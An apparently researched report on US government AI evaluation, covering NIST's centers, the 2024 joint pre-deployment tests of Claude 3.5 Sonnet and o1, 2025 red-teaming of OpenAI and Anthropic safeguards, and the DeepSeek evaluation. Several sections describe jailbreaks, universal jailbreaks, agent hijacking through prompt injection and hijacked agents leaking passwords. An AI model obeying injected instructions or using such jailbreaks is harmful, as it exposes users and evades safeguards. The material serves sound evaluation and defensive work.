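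On December 22, 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centers on AI agents, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from cyberattacks. That is twice what the US center receives in a year. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, operates both (MITRE, 2025). They focus much less on measurement than NIST's earlier university-style centers.

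NIST described the award as an expansion of its existing work with MITRE and did not mention a competition. MITRE ran a cybersecurity research center for NIST under a special federal arrangement, and agencies can often give such centers new work without inviting other bids. NIST has not said whether it did so here. Two years earlier, lawmakers from both parties had objected to a similar lack of explanation about plans involving RAND.

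The main purpose of both centers is to get American companies to use AI, though staff at the infrastructure center will also work on security agents that detect attacks and repair the damage very quickly. In August 2026 NIST brought two of the centers' projects into the Genesis Mission, a White House program to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The manufacturing project is meant to increase drone production tenfold in two years, for civilian and military use, and the cybersecurity project also has two years to meet its goal. NIST reported no results when it announced these goals, which is reasonable because the centers were less than eight months old.

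### AI Forge and research for national security

The US center has a more direct part in AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA, the military's research agency, created in 2026 "in close collaboration" with it. The program pays universities to work on three problems, which NSF described as interpretability (making a model's behavior understandable to people), control (keeping a model within set limits and proving it), and robustness against deliberate attacks. NSF had excluded the last from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems three years earlier.

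Officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met AI companies and agreed on 15 research challenges, which the organizers will revisit every six months. Each university may then submit one five-page proposal per round, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge* on the program's website. A governing council picks some teams to present in person or online, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, negotiates the awards. First-round awards could be worth up to $1.5 million each and would last 12 months.

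The companies' contribution could matter more to a university than the cash, because few universities can afford to run experiments on the largest models. The organizers plan to give the teams access to models and computing power through the cloud. In return, DARPA offers companies help from university researchers and a chance to shape how the government checks AI systems, which is a little uncomfortable because those systems would include the companies' own products.

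Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, which will mean a good deal of paperwork for a university team with many foreign doctoral students. The research is unclassified, and the organizers expect teams to release their work under a license that lets anyone reuse it. The consortium's current rules on what members may say are much more restrictive.

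DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. In late August 2026, after the first round of applications had closed, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

| Program or center | Announced | Sum | How the government chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20 million planned, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy | Open call and review by NSF |
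| TRAILS | May 2023 | $20 million over five years | National competition |
| Carnegie Mellon center | September 2024 | $6 million | Existing NIST grant program, number of applicants not public |
| MITRE centers | December 2025 | $20 million | Expansion of existing work, no competition mentioned |
| AI Forge | 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Proposals, then presentations to a council |

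### Testing a model without seeing it

On March 27, 2026, NIST announced a CRADA between the US center and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops free software for working with confidential data. They aim to find ways of testing an AI system when the model, the test questions or the data must stay secret, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST did not explain how it chose OpenMined.

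In an ordinary test, one side has to trust the other. If the center sends secret questions to a developer's servers, the developer could record them and train its next model on them. If the developer gives the center a copy of the model, thieves could steal it from either the center or the developer. Classified questions make the problem worse, because most of the developer's staff are not legally allowed to read them.

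OpenMined's main software, PySyft, lets researchers analyze data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov. The owner keeps the data on its own computer and gives the researcher a fake sample in the same format. The researcher writes code that works on the sample and sends the code to the owner. The owner checks it, runs it on the real data and returns only the answer.

This works well when only one side has information to protect, but if both do, they need a computer that neither can look inside. NIST has not published the design it will use, but such a test could work as follows.

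Suppose the center has 200 secret multiple-choice questions about attacking a power grid, and a developer has an unreleased model. Both sides first read the test program and agree that it may reveal only the total score. Each then encrypts its own material and sends it to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the agreed program, and the two sides then release their keys to it. The program runs the model on the 200 questions, marks the answers, reports that 124 (62%) were right and deletes everything else. Both sides learn the score without the developer seeing the questions or the center seeing the model.

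This test also has major drawbacks for the center. Its staff can't read the answers, so they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or gave 40 of its answers in the wrong format. They also need proof that the developer supplied the right model and not a weaker version. A score is enough for multiple-choice questions, but an expert has to read a long answer to judge it. The method is therefore better for repeating a well-understood test than for exploring what a new model can do.

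NIST wants to use the research partly to measure how AI affects productivity at work, which may involve employees' records. Even if researchers can request only totals, they may be able to work out an individual's data by requesting several. For example, a researcher who gets the total output of 50 employees and then of 49 of them can subtract to find the remaining employee's output. The data's owner can prevent this by limiting the number of requests or adding small random errors to the answers.

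### Hiring the people who know how to test

The government can also hire experts directly. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as the AI Safety Institute's head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security. She also recruited Adam Russell from the University of Southern California as the institute's chief vision officer and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, as a senior adviser.

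At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the now widely used method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where a team tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. That team later became METR, now one of the government center's partners. In early 2024, very few people outside the AI companies had run a pre-deployment evaluation, and even fewer had led a team that did.

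VentureBeat also reported in March 2024, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano had publicly estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of very powerful AI, a startling view for an official at a measurement agency. But holding a strong opinion about a risk is not a conflict of interest, and it should not change the result of a good test.

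Christiano's connections to developers were a more serious matter. He had worked for OpenAI, and he and Matheny, the head of RAND, were two of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Christiano stepped down from the trust to join the institute, which signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, four months later. Stepping down was right, but it could not remove friendships or old loyalties. The overlap between the trust, RAND and the institute also shows how few people were involved.

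In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to direct the center. Burns had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, including work on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said that officials objected to his past work for Anthropic, which had been in a bitter fight with the administration for months.

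Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and presented the change as the department's own decision. In this account, the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the process of joining. This account and the one from the Post's sources could both be partly true, because a new official's first week is mostly paperwork. However, they disagree about who made the decision, and only the Post's sources connected it to Anthropic.

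Other outlets repeated the Post's version. MeriTalk wrote that the White House removed Burns after realizing where he had worked, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk relied on the Post, so its report is not separate confirmation. It would also be strange if nobody had noticed his last employer before he started, since his experience there was presumably one reason for hiring him.

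If the Post's sources were right, the officials may have had two different worries. One is that Burns would favor Anthropic, and federal ethics rules already address much of that risk. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, so an official with shares in a developer usually has to sell them or stay out of decisions about it. Unless the agency permits it, new officials also generally can't work on matters involving a company that employed them in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. This restriction would be awkward for the director of a small office that tests Anthropic's models, but a deputy could handle those cases.

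The other possible worry is that Burns came from a company the administration regarded as an opponent. No ethics rule could fix that, because he could not change where he had worked. Dismissing people for this reason would also do more damage to recruitment, because other Anthropic researchers would have to assume the government might not want them, however careful they were about conflicts of interest. Anthropic is one of a few companies where people learn to test the most capable models, so the center would lose a large share of its candidates.

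Pay also makes recruitment harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that it needed more resources. Obernolte's bill would give it $20 million a year, but he thought it would eventually need about $100 million.

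Short tours would help with pay, because a researcher might accept a lower salary for two years but not for twenty. They would also worsen one of the conflicts of interest, because someone who expects to return to industry has a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might hire them, even if they own no shares and have never worked for the company whose model they are testing. Federal employees have to withdraw from matters involving a company once they start looking for a job there, but the rule does little about a job they only hope to get. University researchers on leave are a safer choice in this respect because they have a job to go back to, though many have never tested an unreleased frontier model.

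## The first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would let it test their models before release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested one model from each company.

### What the companies promised

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. It would also work with the companies to research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to collaborate closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to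 the companies.

Access after release is still useful, even though anyone can use a model by then, because testers have more time and can study how people use it.

NIST summarized the memorandums but does not seem to have published either. Outsiders therefore don't know what counts as a major new model, how long before release the institute should get it, whether the developer must supply a version with reduced safeguards, or who decides which findings to publish. The terms in NIST's slides from March 2026, such as the waiver of the developers' terms of service, may not match the originals, because a spokesperson told Axios that the two companies' partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

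The memorandums were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The government also could not withdraw a model that failed a test, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government* pointed out. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, doubted that a voluntary commitment would work and compared it with a similar agreement companies made with the UK in 2023.

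The companies had some reason to look cooperative that week. California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to deal with AI's risks instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, saying it was "important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, but both companies still gave the institute models to test that autumn, so the bill can't have been their only reason to cooperate.

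### Two joint tests

The institutes first jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22, 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. For both models, they tested skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Sonnet they also tested safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

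The institutes compared each new model with models that the public could already use. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its June version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The comparison matters because a new model that is no better at hacking than existing ones probably adds little danger, even if its score is high.

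The institutes said only that they had access to each model for "a limited period". Anthropic released Sonnet 54 days after NIST announced the agreements, so the testers probably had less than eight weeks, unless Anthropic gave them access before signing.

The table gives the main scores. The best reference model can differ from row to row. For the hacking challenges, a model got credit if any of its ten attempts succeeded.

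| Test | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges for technical non-experts (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges for apprentices (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
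| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Sonnet scored a little higher than the reference models on most of these tests. OpenAI's o1 mostly scored about the same as them or lower, except on the public hacking challenges. The results section of the technical report and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give o1's score on the apprentice challenges as 36%. The technical report's summary gives 46%, apparently by mistake.

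These scores are now of historical interest. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks the model 117th of the 240 it tracks, down from first of 86 at its release. The method is still worth following in detail because it shows how much work goes into a single percentage and who does it.

### How a hacking test produces a score

The US institute took its 40 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public collection that researchers at Stanford University built from four professional competitions. In each challenge, the player has to break into a system or decode something to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, which a program can then check. The organizers also recorded how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

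Anthropic supplied access to the unreleased model. The institute's staff supplied a virtual computer with standard security tools and the software that turned the model into an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their technical report on Sonnet, describe a simple loop:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
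2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run.
3. The software runs the command on the virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model.

An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag or had written 100 messages. Before the full test, staff did trial runs on a separate set of tasks, reviewed the results by hand and fixed prompts or tools that hindered the model. Otherwise, a badly designed agent could make a capable model look harmless.

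Each model then got ten attempts at each challenge, or 400 in all. In a challenge called skilift, which the first human team solved in five minutes, Sonnet found the flag in four attempts out of ten. Skilift therefore counts as solved in the institute's main score, which is the share of challenges solved at least once. This measure is realistic because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. The institute also calculated the average success rate over all attempts, in which skilift counts as 0.4 of a solved challenge.

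Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges at least once, which gives the 32.5% in the table. Its average success rate was 26.5%. The best reference model solved 14, but a difference of one challenge is well within the margin of error. The hardest challenge Sonnet solved had taken the first human team 75 minutes, and none of the tested models solved a challenge that had taken people longer.

In the second joint test, o1 solved 18 of the same challenges, including three on cryptography that no other model solved. It solved one of these three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one. For this test, the US institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read records of the models' attempts and advised on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in real operations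 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

UK AISI contributed more of its own material. Its staff and outside hacking experts wrote 32 of its 47 challenges and kept them private, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Staff also tried to help Sonnet with a few challenges it had failed. In one, Sonnet kept finding two of the three security flaws but couldn't exploit the most important one, even with hints. This kind of testing takes much longer than an automated run, but it is closer to how a criminal would work with a model.

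### Biology, software and safeguards

The US institute also used public material for the biology test, taking 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a set of practical research problems that PhD-level experts had also answered. Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, correcting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and about as well as them at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use biology software.

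OpenAI's o1 scored below the experts on everything except tables. But when the testers ran it 20 times on each cloning question and took its most common answer, it matched the experts. The testers also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer choices, and most models did worse, which suggests that the choices had helped them. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct length was 379.

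The institutes acknowledged that these tests covered research skills and not knowledge of biological weapons. They thought a better test would have people carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the findings.

To test software and AI development, the US institute gave the models nine tasks, such as training a program to recognize sea life in underwater photographs. A model scored 0% if it made no improvement and 100% if it matched the best human result. UK AISI adapted more than half of its 14 groups of tasks from the non-profit METR, which had also timed human experts on many of them. Universities and non-profits contributed a good deal to these tests, though the agreements were only between the government and the developers.

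The software results also show how uncertain the scores are. Sonnet averaged 57% on the nine jobs when the US institute tested it before its October release. When the institute tested it again for comparison with o1, no reference model averaged more than 49%, so Sonnet's average fell by at least eight points. Its score on the UK's apprentice challenges rose from 36% to 46%. The later tests used the public version of Sonnet, and the institutes had also changed their tests. For example, the US institute allowed 100 messages per job instead of 60, and UK AISI counted 13 apprentice challenges instead of 14. Whatever the cause, these shifts are as large as most of the gaps in the table.

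The test of Sonnet's safeguards had a much clearer result. Testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The US institute found that variants of public jailbreaks got Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the June version. The attack worked on 77.8% of one set of harmful questions at the first try, and on 97.8% within five tries. Sonnet's score on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1% under the attack, so an attacker would still get competent answers.

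UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

### What a result could change

The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before the model's release. The developer could then delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or do nothing. Neither institute could block a release, and neither had set a score at which a model would fail. The institutes warned readers in both technical reports not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe or fit for release.

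Anthropic released Sonnet even though testers had found ways around its safeguards. This was not necessarily reckless, since rival models had the same weakness and the other tests suggested that Sonnet was only modestly more capable than those models. But a regulator could have required Anthropic to block the known attacks first. NIST described no changes that the developers made because of the findings, either in its summary of the o1 test or in its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The developers may have made some privately.

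The public got the results too late to use them in deciding whether to adopt the models at launch. The institutes published their findings four weeks after release for Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1. Anthropic confirmed the joint test of Sonnet in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI mentioned the o1 test in its safety report on the model but left out the results.

Low scores were also weak evidence that a model was harmless. Solving a hacking challenge shows that a model has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt. The institutes expected users to discover techniques that they had missed, and they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. The testers worked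 around some of the tool and formatting problems, but thought a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

A developer could itself have run all four of the public collections that the US institute used, so the institute's main contribution was its independence and the chance to test rival companies' models on the same tasks. Independence matters because a company that grades its own models has a reason to be generous. But this work doesn't require a government, since METR or a university could do it with enough money and access.

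### The TRAINS Taskforce

The government can offer classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states, which no private tester has. On November 20, 2024, the day after the Sonnet results came out, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring that knowledge into its tests.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members. The institute chaired it, and the other members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Homeland Security Department; and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop new tests together, attack models to find weaknesses, and assess risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military power. By May 2026, more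 than ten agencies had people in the group.

One of the ten laboratories was Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Its representatives were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI. Baweja said they could help determine whether a model posed risks to the public or could assist harmful activities, according to PNNL (2024).

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of why this expertise has to come from the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A developer's staff might get a model to write a page about a weapon, but without that information they couldn't tell whether the page was correct or only plausible. A weapons physicist at an Energy Department laboratory could judge the page and write test questions about the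 steps that are the real obstacles to building a bomb.

A developer can't easily hire people for this expertise, because a retired weapons scientist must still keep classified information secret after joining an AI company. The rules for biology and hacking are looser because much of the relevant science is public. But intelligence agencies may know which methods a hostile state has tried and where it got stuck. Testers can use that knowledge to focus on the help from a model that would matter most to an attacker.

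Secrecy makes the test findings harder to use. If the testers can tell a developer only that its model is too helpful on some topic, the developer has to guess which answers to block and may block harmless ones too. Classified findings are most useful when the developer has a few employees with security clearances who can hear the details. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the tests.

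The o1 test gave an early indication of how this could work. Hacking specialists took part, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. But the biology tests used public questions, so the results published in 2024 do not show how much the government's secret knowledge added.

### Advice from the Homeland Security board

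In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security also created a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and airports. Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the board. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil-rights leaders, academics, a state governor and a mayor.

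In November 2024 the department published voluntary guidance it had developed with the board. The guidance divided responsibilities among companies that provide computing power, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, it recommended that developers test their models for dangerous abilities.

The board brought in a wider range of views than the testing agreements did. A civil-rights leader on the board could object if the guidance ignored discrimination, whereas nobody from civil society had a formal part in the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the board relied on what its members knew and were willing to share. If a chief executive said that a model was safe to use in a power plant, the other members could not check the claim. The institute's testers could try the models themselves, and in doing so they found a weakness in Sonnet's safeguards.

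The board was also easier to abolish. In January 2025, the new Trump administration ended all memberships of the Homeland Security Department's advisory committees, including the board's, about nine months after the board was set up. The testing agreements were just as voluntary and came from the same 2023 order, but they survived the change of government, probably because the new administration still wanted to know what the models could do.

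## A new mission and what company testing found, January 2025 to April 2026

Under the new administration, the testing became more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the US and UK institutes worked with the companies for months and helped fix the problems they found, but the public heard about most of this from the companies.

### The new mission

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the center's new mission of June 2025 as a complete break with the past. In the Commerce Department's announcement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was strange because the AI Safety Institute's guidance was voluntary and the institute could not block a release.

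Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. The advocacy group ARI thought the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

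ARI was right about the testing. On January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, the institute published tests of agent hijacking, the use of prompt injection to turn an AI agent against its user. Working with UK AISI, its staff raised the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. NIST's article *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* now has the center's name on it, and hijacking became one of the center's main subjects.

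Carvao was right about much of the rest. Lutnick's six tasks dropped the institute's original social concerns and gave much more weight to competition with foreign developers.

The center's role as industry's "primary point of contact" is mainly a convenience. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help a hostile state can go to one office, which can then bring in the military, the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies. The role gives the center no authority over those agencies, which can still deal with developers directly.

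Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more specific work. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the center had to collaborate with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers. The plan also required it to study leading Chinese models and publish its evaluations. The center therefore told American developers about their weaknesses privately, but published those of a Chinese developer.

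### Scale AI as an outside evaluator

The institute had also looked for a way to test more models than its staff could handle. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, announced that the institute had chosen it as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's researchers would design tests with the institute, and developers could volunteer their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Small developers stood to gain most, because they could use tests they might not be able to build themselves.

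Scale AI had conflicts of interest, however. It sold data to some of the companies whose models it might test. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Lutnick's mission statement that month provided for agreements with evaluators as well as developers, and NIST still listed Scale AI among the center's partners in March 2026. Neither side seems to have published any test results from the arrangement, so it is hard to tell how much testing took place.

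### What OpenAI reported

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the US center and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects, one with each government.

The US center tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the center's staff early access so they could learn how the system was built. They attacked the product after its release in July and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

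The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. They then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Testers with less time might have concluded that the flaws were harmless. The attack also took expertise in both conventional hacking and machine learning, and few testers have both. But despite early access, the product was released with serious flaws, and customers were exposed to them until the center's staff found them.

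UK AISI's project began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. After each round of testing, OpenAI strengthened the prototype and UK AISI tested it again. The two teams met about once a week.

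OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than a customer gets. It gave the testers versions of the models with some safeguards removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could continue testing.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response to some, OpenAI changed the product's engineering. In response to others, it changed how it enforced its policies or trained its monitoring models. OpenAI did not disclose how long these changes took.

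The unusual access makes the number of weaknesses look worse than it was. An ordinary attacker can't read a monitor's reasoning and may lose an account after a few suspicious requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of the project. Finding a universal jailbreak that got past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

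### What Anthropic reported

The US and British governments tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They tried several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) does not separate the American findings from the British ones.

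Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. They also saw the classifier scores for each attempt, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. Anthropic also shared documents on the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses and the exact rules on prohibited content. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

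Anthropic gave five examples of what the testers found or built: attacks using hidden instructions, a universal jailbreak, disguised requests, attacks tailored to Anthropic's particular defenses, and an automated system that turned a weak attack into a strong one. The company patched the weaknesses that the hidden instructions exploited. In response to the universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking one. It was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its defenses when it published the account.

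| | OpenAI and the US center | OpenAI and UK AISI | Anthropic and both governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | ChatGPT Agent | Biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, models with fewer safeguards, monitors' reasoning, internal rules | Several versions of the classifiers, models with and without safeguards, classifier scores, internal documents |
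| Weaknesses | Two flaws | More than a dozen reports | Five examples, no total |
| Time to fix | Within one business day | No figure | No figure |

### How far to trust the accounts

The companies chose what to disclose. They had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws, so the ones they described are probably real. But they had good reasons to leave out flaws they had not fixed, since publishing those would have helped attackers and hurt the companies' reputations. OpenAI's repair time of one business day is impressive, but outsiders can't tell whether it was typical.

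Neither government published a fuller account than the companies did. Thirteen days after the companies' posts, NIST wrote that the work had led to "concrete security improvements" and directed readers to the posts for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave its testers in-depth access, including to tools and details of safeguards that the public cannot see, but it also lists no findings.

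The institutes published scores and methods from the 2024 joint tests but described no changes that the developers made, whereas in 2025 the companies described changes but gave few measurements. Anthropic, for example, did not report how often attacks on its classifiers succeeded before and after the repairs. The new arrangement is probably better for product safety, because testers can check whether a repair works. However, it makes companies' safeguards harder to compare.

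### Testing DeepSeek without its help

The center published much more about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with it. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. The center ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

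On September 30, 2025, the center published a 69-page report comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center did not need DeepSeek's help to test its models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies.

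The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks, and up to 80% more according to iHLS, a security news site. The two countries' models were about equal on science and general knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* claims that the American models won every test, which is a stronger claim than NIST made.

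DeepSeek did much worse on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying hijacking rates, and 12% against 1% would be less worrying than 96% against 8%.

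The center also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also reported.

Such results can depend heavily on language. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

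### Was the DeepSeek test fair?

Lutnick used the report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's own language was also political. It called the Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The evaluators, however, described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

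The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions and so has an interest in the reputation of open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argued that the center had found no backdoors or spyware and had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer, which does not.

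He is right that these are different risks. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to DeepSeek. But its agents can still be hijacked, and an agent that obeys a malicious email is dangerous wherever it runs, so the center's security results matter to those users too. The center didn't report a backdoor, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since a hidden behavior may appear only in circumstances that the testers didn't try.

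Hartford also objected that the center had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. If open models in general are easier to jailbreak, the problem may have little to do with China. The objection is fair but overstated, because one of the four American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, is also open. NIST's summary gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have helped to test the objection, especially as Hartford considers that model easy to jailbreak.

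His complaint that outsiders can't repeat tests on private benchmarks is weaker, because secrecy keeps models from learning the answers in training. The center could let an independent group check its private questions without publishing them.

The center's next major test of DeepSeek is some evidence against the charge of propaganda. In April 2026 the center found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An office that only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would probably not have published the cost result, which reversed its own finding from seven months earlier.

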